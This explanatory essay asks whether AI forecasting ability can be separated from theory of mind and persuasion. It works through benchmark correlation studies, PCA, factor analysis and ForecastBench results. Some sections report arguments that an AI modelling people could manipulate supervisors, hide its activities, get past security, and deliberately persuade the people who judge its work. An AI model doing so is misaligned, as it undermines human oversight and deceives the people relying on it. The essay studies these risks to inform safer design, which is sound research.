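# Cross-benchmark correlations in language models as evidence on whether forecasting and social skill can be separated

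## Why would anyone want an AI that forecasts well but reads and persuades people poorly?

A large language model is an AI system trained first to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on most of the others, even when the subjects look unrelated. Some readers of those scores conclude that nobody could build an AI with one of the underlying skills and without another. This conclusion matters most when a welcome skill, such as forecasting world events, would come with a dangerous one, such as reading and persuading people.

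A company might want to offer governments and the public accurate probabilities for wars, elections, epidemics and prices, but not want the same product to be able to manipulate its users or outmanoeuvre the staff who supervise it. It would need to know whether an AI can forecast well without also having those abilities.

Accurate forecasts could help people avoid disasters, and some organisations already pay for them. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, attributes most of the risk of human extinction to "unforced errors". On that view, nearly everyone in power wants to avoid the catastrophe, but many misjudge how likely it is. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy forecasts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), but the forecasting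 startup Mantic has also worked for the British government.

AI systems can probably now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several AI systems level with superforecasters, the small group of people with the best forecasting records, though it extrapolated the human results from forecasts made in 2024. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explained that the builders of these systems start with the same language models behind the rest of the AI boom, then add private data and ways of combining several models' answers. The best AI forecasters therefore have whatever social skill their underlying models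 have.

The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a dangerously persuasive AI as less like a salesman than like an adviser whom it is in your interest to trust. The difficulty is noticing when the advice is off. A forecaster with a long record of being right is this kind of adviser.

### The skills in question

Forecasting skill is the ability to assign accurate probabilities to real events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. One question in the Metaculus Cup was whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. If a forecaster says 70% and the restriction passes, the error is 0.3. The Brier score squares that error, giving 0.09, and averages the squares over all questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

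Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want, know or intend. In the standard example, the Sally-Anne test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) put language models inside the scene and told them to bring about a belief by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did far worse at planting false beliefs than at answering questions about them. The researchers could not confirm a difference for GPT-5. Inferring beliefs and creating them are therefore different tasks, but a gap between them in one model may not appear in another.

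Opponent modelling means predicting what a particular opponent will do and choosing moves accordingly. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the term to competitive games such as chess, where programs normally assumed a perfect opponent and could do better by exploiting a real one's weaknesses. It doesn't require reasoning about the opponent's mind. In "fictitious play", a method from 1951, a player counts the opponent's past moves and assumes the opponent will keep playing them with the same frequencies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the player would choose paper against someone who had played rock in eight of ten rounds.

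Persuasion is changing what a person believes or does through communication. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons for the listener to weigh, from manipulation, which works around the listener's reasoning. For example, a chatbot persuades an investor rationally if it shows them a fund's fees and past losses, but manipulates them if it hides the losses and invents a deadline. In experiments with 10,101 participants on public policy, finance and health, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could shift both beliefs and behaviour. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether participants' beliefs or behaviour changed.

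Social skill is the umbrella term for theory of mind, opponent modelling and persuasion, which may themselves come apart.

A developer may not want a system that persuades poorly, because a forecast that nobody believes does no good. Hindustan Times counts the ability to explain a forecast as useful because it helps to win over decision-makers. Forethought asks more specifically for "asymmetric persuasion", a high ability to convince people of true things relative to the ability to convince them of anything. This is harder to train for, since checking whether someone changed their mind is easier than checking whether they changed it towards the truth.

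### The case for AI that does not model people

Some researchers wanted capable AI without social skill before the current AI forecasters existed. In a 2019 essay, Kumar, of the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, urged their field to put more effort into systems that work without "human models". These are models of human preferences, approval, behaviour or thinking.

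Proponents mainly argue that people could judge such an AI's work more reliably. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city. People test it on made-up city data, the designs look sensible, and the AI supplies metrics and arguments for them. If the AI has a great deal of information about transit but none about its judges, a design that looks good to them is probably good. An AI that also has information about what its judges approve of could use it to win their approval, so that approval is weaker evidence that the design is good.

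As an invented example, suppose half of all candidate designs are sound, and the judges pass 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. Then 90% of the designs that pass are sound. If a system that understands its judges gets 60% of the unsound designs through, that share drops to 60%, even though the judges are just as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test, where a pupil studies past papers instead of the material and the mark becomes a worse and worse measure of what the pupil knows.

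Proponents of leaving people out concede that it does not remove the problem entirely. Engineers who reject odd-looking designs and rebuild the system will, over enough rounds, select for systems that happen to fool them. The proponents expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only between versions of the system.

This argument applies only partly to forecasting. A forecast of next month's inflation can be checked next month, and understanding the judges won't change the result. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives forecasting accuracy as a case where ground truth is relatively easy to come by. But many of the questions governments care about can't be checked this way. For forecasts more than a year out, the 2024 Forethought essay predicts that developers will fall back on human feedback. Causal questions are even harder to check. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting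 Agenda* (November 2026) gives the example of whether one party's victory would hurt the economy, which never resolves cleanly because only one of the two futures happens. People then have to judge the reasoning, and an AI that knows them well can tailor its reasoning to their preferences.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a first attempt at very advanced AI may contain bugs, and they expect a faulty system to do less harm if it knows less about people. A good psychological model of humans would make it easier for the system to hide its activities, get past security and persuade a supervisor. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. They also raise more speculative concerns, such as that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

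The essay acknowledges some difficulties. A transit system serves people, so even specifying the task involves describing them, and an abstract puzzle still reveals something about whoever set it. It is also unclear how to use an AI well if it doesn't understand what its users want.

### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight and usefulness

Two years later Garrabrant publicly debated the idea with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who was more sceptical of it. Garrabrant began by revising what he meant by "close". He now feared that an overseer could not tell modelling people from manipulating them, more than that a system would drift from one into the other. He thought that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about humans. He saw no comparable hope of telling whether its thinking about humans is innocent or manipulative.

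Shah replied that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task. Physics requires little knowledge of people and marketing requires a lot, whoever supplies the training feedback.

The two of them then noticed a problem with the 2019 proposal. An overseer who grades only results can avoid giving the system much information about people, since a protein structure is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. But an overseer who wants to catch bad reasoning early has to grade the steps as well, and those grades reveal a lot about how humans think and what they approve of. Shah had not appreciated this before the conversation. He guessed, stressing that he had made the number up, that grading the steps might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans, but a marketing system only about 1% more.

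Oversight teaches a system about people, so a developer who wants to keep the system ignorant of them has to give up some oversight. The result is a system that found its own way of reasoning, which may be alien and hard to follow. Garrabrant thought the two risks were too different in kind to rank and wanted people working on both, while Shah would have put the resources into oversight.

Shah also expected systems without human models to be uncompetitive, because so many useful tasks involve people. He allowed exceptions such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He also doubted that a system's ignorance of people would protect anyone for long, because a vastly capable system with its own goals could learn about them quickly once it had a reason to. Garrabrant claimed little more for the approach than that it was neglected. He saw only a small, though not negligible,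 chance that such systems would be enough to bring humanity through safely.

Forecasting world events sits awkwardly on Shah's scale. A hurricane has no intentions to read, while a coalition negotiation consists of little else.

### Why benchmark correlations came into it, and which claim they bear on

The debate assumes that developers can speed up some capabilities relative to others, and Forethought says that distinctions like these matter for decisions only if developers can do this. Benchmark scores seem to offer a quick test of that assumption, with a discouraging result. Astral Codex Ten remarks in passing that "all AI capabilities are correlated", and if every skill rises with every other, withholding one looks hopeless.

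In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to the debate over whether AI safety can advance faster than general capability. They tested whether benchmarks meant to measure safety measure anything besides general ability. They computed a single capability score for each chat model from its results on twelve ordinary benchmarks, then correlated that score with each safety benchmark. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variance in the ordinary benchmark results. It had a correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench, a conversation test whose scoring imitates human preferences. They concluded that many safety benchmarks largely track capability, and that safety research should pursue goals "empirically separable" from it.

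That is a reasonable use of correlations if the aim is to stop a company from presenting a bigger model as a safer one. Concluding that nobody can train forecasting without persuasion requires further argument, because "separable" can mean at least three things.

Two skills are *statistically distinct* if models' scores on them are uncorrelated after controlling for general capability. This is a claim about a population of models rather than about any single model.

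Two skills are *separable in training* if a developer can raise or withhold one without a matching change in the other. The direct way to test this is to intervene, either by training a model on forecasting questions and measuring its persuasion before and after, or by filtering its training data and measuring which skills get worse. Ren and colleagues cite evidence of this kind from methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable in general.

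Finally, two skills may *use different machinery*, meaning that different computations inside the model produce them. Performance is weak evidence of whether they do. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs and move probabilities the researchers knew exactly. Training on good moves raised a small model's average score as the seeker against one such program from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match. A second version of the model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained with a somewhat different format, also played better, but in a small test on six recorded matches, its reports of what its opponent believed were less accurate than a constant guess. Xie and colleagues caution that none of their measures alone identifies the algorithm inside the model.

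None of these claims implies the others. Two skills could use the same internal mechanisms and still be separable in practice, if the developer trains the model to refuse one use of them. Skills that depend on different mechanisms could also always appear together, because models learn both from the same books and conversations.

Correlations across models are direct evidence only of whether skills are statistically distinct. The *Safetywashing* sample consists of ordinary chat models, from families such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose developers wanted them to be good at most things. None of those developers tried to build a strong forecaster that knows little about people. A high correlation in this sample therefore describes what happens when developers let every skill improve, though it is some evidence of how hard it would be to hold social skill back. A low correlation would not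 show that a developer could improve forecasting alone, because two scores can vary independently across existing models and still both rise sharply when someone trains hard on one of them.

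## How do scores on many benchmarks reduce to a few components?

*Safetywashing* computes its single capability score using principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many correlated scores with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variance between models as possible. Most published evidence that AI skills rise together uses PCA or a related method, factor analysis. Both are simple enough to work through on a small table, and doing so makes it easier to see what conclusions a figure like "80% of the variance" can support.

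### PCA on a small table

Suppose five models have taken tests of maths, coding and negotiation, with these invented scores in per cent:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 50 |

Models D and E do well at maths and coding, and A and B do badly. Model C is average at both but negotiates better than any of the others.

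Analysts usually start by standardising the scores: they subtract the benchmark's mean from each score and divide by the benchmark's standard deviation, which is 14.1 points for all three tests here. Model E's 70 in maths is 20 points above the mean, so it becomes 1.41, while its 50 in negotiation equals the mean and becomes 0. Without this step, a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than the others.

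Next, we correlate maths with coding by multiplying each model's standardised scores on the two benchmarks and averaging the products over the five models. The products are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the correlation is 0.8. Negotiation has a correlation of 0.6 with both maths and coding. All three correlations are positive, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold.

Then look for the weighted sum of the three standardised scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could inflate the variance by choosing bigger weights. The best weights turn out to be 0.60 for maths, 0.60 for coding and 0.54 for negotiation, and the resulting sum has a variance of 2.34. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so there are 3 units to account for, and this first component holds 78% of them. (The 2.34 is an eigenvalue of the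 table of correlations.)

The three weights are nearly equal, so the component is close to a plain average. Exactly equal weights would have given a variance of 2.33. When researchers speak of a model's general capability, they mean a first component like this one, with positive weight on nearly every benchmark.

PCA then repeats the search among weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first. The second component has weights of −0.38 on maths, −0.38 on coding and +0.84 on negotiation, and accounts for 15% of the variance. A model has a high value on this component if it negotiates better than its maths and coding scores would predict. The third component accounts for the remaining 7% and reflects the difference between maths and coding scores.

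Model C ranks third of the five on the general component, well behind D. That component alone doesn't show that C is the best negotiator in the table.

### Factor analysis, and how many factors to keep

PCA makes no allowance for measurement error. A score depends partly on a benchmark's own quirks, such as the wording of its questions or the answer format it requires, and PCA counts that variation as capability. Factor analysis, which psychologists use on human test scores, gives each benchmark an error term of its own. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, writes it as

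$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of a model's benchmark scores and $f$ is its position on a few hidden factors. $L$ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark is related to each factor, and $e$ is the part of each score that the factors don't explain. PCA amounts to the same equation without $e$.

In the invented table, a single factor with loadings of 0.89 on maths, 0.89 on coding and 0.67 on negotiation reproduces all three correlations, because multiplying two benchmarks' loadings gives the correlation between them. Squaring a loading gives the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor explains, which is 80% each for maths and coding and 45% for negotiation. The average is 68%, whereas PCA gave 78% on the same scores, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable. Some studies make comparison harder still by reporting a factor's share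 of the *common* variance, which leaves the error terms out of the total.

The other 55% of the variance in negotiation scores goes into that benchmark's error term. A skill that only one benchmark measures tends to look like error, so this variance may be noise or a real talent for negotiation that the other two tests don't pick up. One negotiation test isn't enough to tell which, but a second could settle it. If the two tests correlated more strongly than the general factor predicts, a negotiation factor would appear.

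The analyst also has to decide how many components to keep, since even random numbers produce a first component. In random tables of five models and three benchmarks, that component holds more than half of the variance on average, so the 78% above is not remarkable. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the real table with many random ones that have the same number of rows and columns. It keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the eigenvalue of the same rank in nearly all of the random tables, usually 95% of them. An older rule, named after Henry Kaiser, tends to keep more components. It keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning one that holds more variance than a single benchmark.

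### Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied components like these to scaling laws in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. An ordinary scaling law is a curve that relates a model's performance to its training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train it. Fitting one properly means training the same kind of model at many sizes, which few researchers can afford. Public model families usually come in only three to five sizes, and the families differ in how much skill they get from a given amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues wanted to fit scaling laws using all the public models at once.

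They collected 77 base models, meaning models that have not yet had training to follow instructions, from 21 families. They used eight benchmarks:

- MMLU, for general knowledge
- ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande, for common sense
- GSM8K, for school mathematics
- HumanEval, for programming
- TruthfulQA, for truthfulness
- XWinograd, for ability in several languages

The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third was mainly programming.

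They centred the scores but did not divide by the standard deviation, reasoning that most scores already ran from 0 to 1. This gives benchmarks with more widely spread scores more influence on the components. HellaSwag scores in their data run from 0.27 to 0.89, while TruthfulQA scores run only from 0.32 to 0.60. TruthfulQA also partly runs against the general trend. In the Pythia family, the smallest model scores 0.48 on it and the largest 0.33, while HellaSwag scores rise from 0.27 to 0.70. This difference therefore had less effect on the components than it would have had if the scores were standardised.

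Three equations make up an observational scaling law. The first says that a few components are enough to describe the benchmark results:

$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^\top S_m$$

$B_{i,m}$ is the error of model $m$ on benchmark $i$, $S_m$ is the model's position on the three components, and $\gamma_i$ holds that benchmark's weights. The second equation links those positions to compute:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

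$C_m$ is training compute, which Ruan and colleagues estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For Llama-2-7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²² operations. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are specific to model family $f$, so models from different families can have different component scores even with the same training compute. Within families that used a consistent training recipe, compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component.

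The third equation gets from components to a new task:

$$E_m \approx h\,\sigma(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha)$$

$E_m$ is the model's error rate on the task, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. As the sum inside the brackets falls from 2 to −2, the curve drops from 0.88 to 0.12, so steady movement along the components can look like a sudden jump in ability. The constant $h$ accounts for the answers a model would get right by guessing, and in most experiments it was 1.

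The first and third equations don't require knowing a model's compute. OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-4, but its benchmark scores are enough to place it on the components. Ruan and colleagues could also convert any model's position into the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it, which puts very different models on one scale.

To test the curves, the researchers fitted them to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and used them to predict the scores of the other 30. The tasks included arithmetic and word unscrambling, which earlier researchers had called "emergent" because the ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size. Predictions from three components were much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. Three components also gave more reliable results across tasks than one, two or four, so the second and third were useful even though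 together they explain only about 17% of the variance.

The predictions of agent performance are the most suggestive result for persuasion. AgentBench and AgentBoard test models on tasks that require actions over many rounds, which none of the benchmarks behind the components required. Ruan and colleagues repeated the PCA on instruction-tuned models, held out the top 10% on each agent benchmark, including GPT-4, and accurately predicted their scores from models more than ten points weaker. Only a handful of models were in the test, though, and when the researchers held out the top fifth on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat low. Programming had a large weight in both fits.

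In May 2024 the researchers published their fitted formulas and promised to test them on future models. By September they had 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used to fit the formulas. The forecasts for the "emergent" tasks held up. Those for school mathematics without step-by-step reasoning were slightly off, but still better than forecasts based on compute. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because nobody could have tuned the formulas to the new models.

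Ruan and colleagues had no test of forecasting real events, theory of mind or persuasion, either in their benchmark battery or among the tasks they set out to predict. Their method also partly failed on a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet. The predicted curve did not match the actual scores closely, and they suspected that their benchmarks did not cover the ability the task needs. Their data therefore cannot show whether persuasion would be as predictable as the agent tasks or less predictable, like phonetic transcription.

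### One large component and a disputed number of small ones

Two groups of psychometricians had already looked for a general factor in language models. Kearns recounts that Burnell and colleagues, in 2023, analysed 29 models on HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, and found three correlated factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, which they attributed to the small sample. Ilić and Gignac, in 2024, removed near-duplicates from 3,862 models on a public leaderboard, leaving 591. They tried to group the tests by the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They did get one with a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

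Later studies with more models and harder tests still find a large general component. The simplest evidence is a table of pairwise correlations from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. These are rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the size of the gaps between them. The median correlation across about 15 benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (These last two figures are reversed in Epoch AI's notes on method, but only the order given here fits its remark that correlations are "nearly as high across benchmark categories".) Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, so individual correlations are rough.

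*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Parallel analysis kept one factor. It accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) built a much wider table, called WILD, by giving 65 models the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They left out models that reason at length before answering, mainly because of the cost. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported up to three factors. Using a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, their method could predict its accuracy on 112 other tasks to within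 7 percentage points on average.

Kearns, by contrast, kept five factors after analyzing 4,395 models from the same public leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac used, scored on 19 small tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One of the tasks is detecting sarcasm, which has some bearing on reading a speaker's intent. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, but individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, with the highest between two tasks about recalling details from lists. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that Maimon and colleagues found as many as eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using Kaiser's rule and a threshold for the variance covered.

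So the number of factors depends a good deal on the analyst's choices. Including more models makes parallel analysis less strict, because chance correlations are smaller in larger random tables. But Krumdick and colleagues point out that most models on the leaderboard Kearns used are adaptations of a few base models, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks. Using narrow tasks also leaves more room for small factors. Kearns's second-largest factor drew on four tasks, including a puzzle about tracking objects as people swap them. A broad benchmark would have averaged these tasks together with everything else.

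How much the first factor dominates can depend on how a study adjusts the scores. When Kearns corrected for guessing and stretched the ends of the scale, where a single point is harder to gain, the 72% factor was replaced by two factors of about 40% each. When Zhu stretched the scale in a similar way on different data, the first factor's share rose to 92%. A difference between studies of 65% versus 85% therefore shouldn't be given much weight.

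Zhu's own analysis is the best test so far of whether a particular group of benchmarks is distinct from the rest. It uses a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the same source that Haznitrama and colleagues used. Four of the twelve benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. Complete scores were available for 96 configurations, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two.

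The first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79 from random data. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept only one factor. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Three factors, two more than parallel analysis had retained, explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero, and a similar gain appeared on the eight non-economic benchmarks. However, with methods that use decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the plain average predicted better than the three factors. If the gain found with the linear method is real, parallel analysis discarded components that contain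 usable information about what models can do.

### What the second component contains

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains only about half of the variance. The share may be lower because the benchmarks are more varied, including video, computer use and a factory-building game, and because Epoch AI filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models. The component's weights on the main benchmarks are still all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark.

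The second component was borderline under parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights on video, vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest are all OpenAI's. Epoch AI connects this pattern with Anthropic's known focus on coding agents, and takes it as slight evidence that the general component reflects developers working on many skills at once more than it reflects a single deep ability.

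This is an encouraging but weak precedent for separating forecasting from social skill. It suggests that one company's priorities can have a visible but small effect on the pattern of scores.

### Is the general component fading?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general component's dominance has already peaked. Krakauer treats successive model releases as a population that changes over time, and asks whether one component always dominates to the same degree. Across five benchmarks and the 19 models with complete scores, the first component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40–60% for human mental tests.

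On four benchmarks, the first component's share varied with when the models were released. It was 79% for models released up to February 2023, 92% for the following year, 80% for the middle of 2024, and 64% from September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. Krakauer suggests that the new models split a general ability into depth of search, which helps with hard mathematics, and breadth of recall. If so, skills that used to improve together might now be becoming less correlated.

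The four periods behind this result contain only three, eight, seven and four models. Three models can differ in at most two independent ways, so the first component must explain at least half of the variance, whatever their scores. With four models, the minimum is a third. Krakauer acknowledges that the small samples make the statistical conclusions provisional. Models released close together also differ less in overall ability, which lowers the correlations between their scores even if nothing else has changed. In Zhu's much larger table, from well into the era of reasoning models, one component still explains 79% of the variance. Scores may be gradually splitting into more components, but the evidence so far is weak.

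### What "low-dimensional" does and does not mean

Researchers describe tables like these as low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers per model are enough to reproduce most of its scores on the benchmarks in the table. This can help save money on testing. But it doesn't show that models have only a few abilities, or that whatever lies outside the first component is too small to matter.

A component's share of the variance depends on how many benchmarks measure it. Suppose we add eight more technical tests to the invented table, and they correlate with the existing tests as maths and coding do. The share of the component that distinguishes good negotiators then falls from 15% to 5%, even though Model C negotiates as well as before. Benchmark collections contain many maths and coding tests because the answers are easy to mark, so a social skill could be important in the world and still account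 for little of the variance.

The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in Ruan and colleagues' table of benchmark scores, but individual models in the table can still be much better at one skill than another. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small model that its developers trained specifically on code, solves 48% of the HumanEval programming problems, while Llama-65B, which used about seven times the training compute, solves 23%. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, DeepSeek-Coder scores 53% and Llama-65B scores 86%. Developers were therefore able to improve one skill much more than another, at least for coding, where suitable training data are plentiful.

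PCA and factor analysis also use only the differences between models. If every model in a table were equally persuasive, persuasion would contribute nothing to any component, even if they were all very persuasive. A benchmark that every model has mastered contributes nothing for the same reason.

Factor analysis also cannot reveal a skill that none of the benchmarks test. After finding their single factor, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten recent models three tests from neuropsychology. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, much as expected if models have one general ability. But one part of that score, a set of visual pattern-completion puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with the same average. With at most ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, so this does not establish that the puzzles measure a separate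 ability. Still, the earlier factor analysis, in which every benchmark had a high loading, could not have shown this result.

Krumdick and colleagues similarly warn that extended dialogue may need abilities that WILD does not represent well. Its 163 tasks consist mainly of short questions with clear right answers. Changing someone's mind usually takes an extended dialogue, and a forecast has no right answer until the outcome is known. Finding out how closely either skill follows the general component requires testing models on that skill and comparing the results with their scores on the component.

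## How closely does forecasting accuracy follow general capability?

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of the same name with two measures of each model's general capability. More capable models forecast better, but the relationship was loose.

### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks the institute releases a set of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The first sets had 1,000 questions and later ones have 500. Models can't have memorised answers such as next month's inflation rate, whereas the questions and answers in ordinary benchmarks often end up in training data.

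Half of the questions in the newer sets are market questions, which come from forecasting sites and betting markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket. One example is whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between June and September 2025. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates by filling in a template with public data. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain month than its recent monthly average.

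Every answer is a probability. Suppose a model gives 80% to a swimmer keeping her world record, 30% to the riots increasing and 10% to casualties reaching 100. The record stands, the riots increase and casualties stay below 100. The errors are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which square to 0.04, 0.49 and 0.01. A plain Brier score would average these to 0.18, mostly because of the miss on the riots. ForecastBench weights the two question types equally, so it first averages the two dataset questions to 0.265, then averages that with the market question's 0.01, for an overall score of about 0.14.

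In 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's scored 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when its prompt included the market's current price. Without the price, no model did better than 0.136.

### The correlations from 2024

Karger and colleagues compared 17 models, first measuring capability by rating on Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The correlation between Arena rating and Brier score was −0.68, so models with higher ratings tended to make smaller forecasting errors. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003).

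The second measure was the logarithm of training compute, which gave a correlation of −0.67. This evidence is weaker (p = 0.046), and a p-value that high for so strong a correlation implies a sample of only about nine models.

On the fitted lines, 100 more Arena points or ten times the compute would lower the Brier score by about 0.03, slightly more than the gap between the best model and the superforecasters.

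The R-squared (the square of the correlation) for Arena rating was 0.47, so about half of the variance in forecasting scores was left unexplained. Only part of that half could reflect a separate talent for forecasting. Some of it is luck: the 95% confidence interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score ran from 0.099 to 0.146, although the models answered the same questions and so shared much of the luck. Some of it also arises because Arena rating is a rough measure of capability. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.62 between Arena ratings and their capability score.

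*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Across 23 models, the index's rank correlation with accuracy on ForecastBench was also 0.68, with the sign flipped so that a positive figure means more capable models forecast better. The median correlation between two benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* is 0.73, so forecasting looks almost typical.

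But a benchmark should correlate more strongly with a broad index than with another single benchmark, because the index averages out each test's quirks. If one general factor produced all of Epoch AI's correlations, a typical benchmark would correlate with that factor at about 0.85, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.73. By that estimate, forecasting follows general capability less closely than most benchmarks do. But with only 23 models, forecasting's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.85, so it may follow general capability as closely as a typical benchmark does.

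### Did the trend predict later models?

Karger and colleagues extended their line and estimated that models would match superforecasters at an Arena rating of about 1406, with a 95% confidence interval from 1346 to 1633. (The line as published gives 0.087 at that rating, and reaches the superforecasters' 0.096 at about 1376.)

The interval is too wide for a good test because the fitted line falls by 0.086 across it, which is nearly as large as the superforecasters' score. Arena ratings are also relative to the other models on the site, so the same rating may not indicate the same ability two years later.

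In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported forecasting scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. For dataset questions alone, the projected date was June 2026. In March 2026, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) reported a later date for overall parity, March 2027.

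AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, a month earlier than the October estimate had projected. In July the institute reported probable overall parity, four months earlier than projected. A test of whether the top system, from the company Cassi AI, differed from the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is almost no evidence of a difference in either direction. Drawing a straight line through a few past models had therefore predicted parity quite well, although the entries that reached it had advantages that plain models lack.

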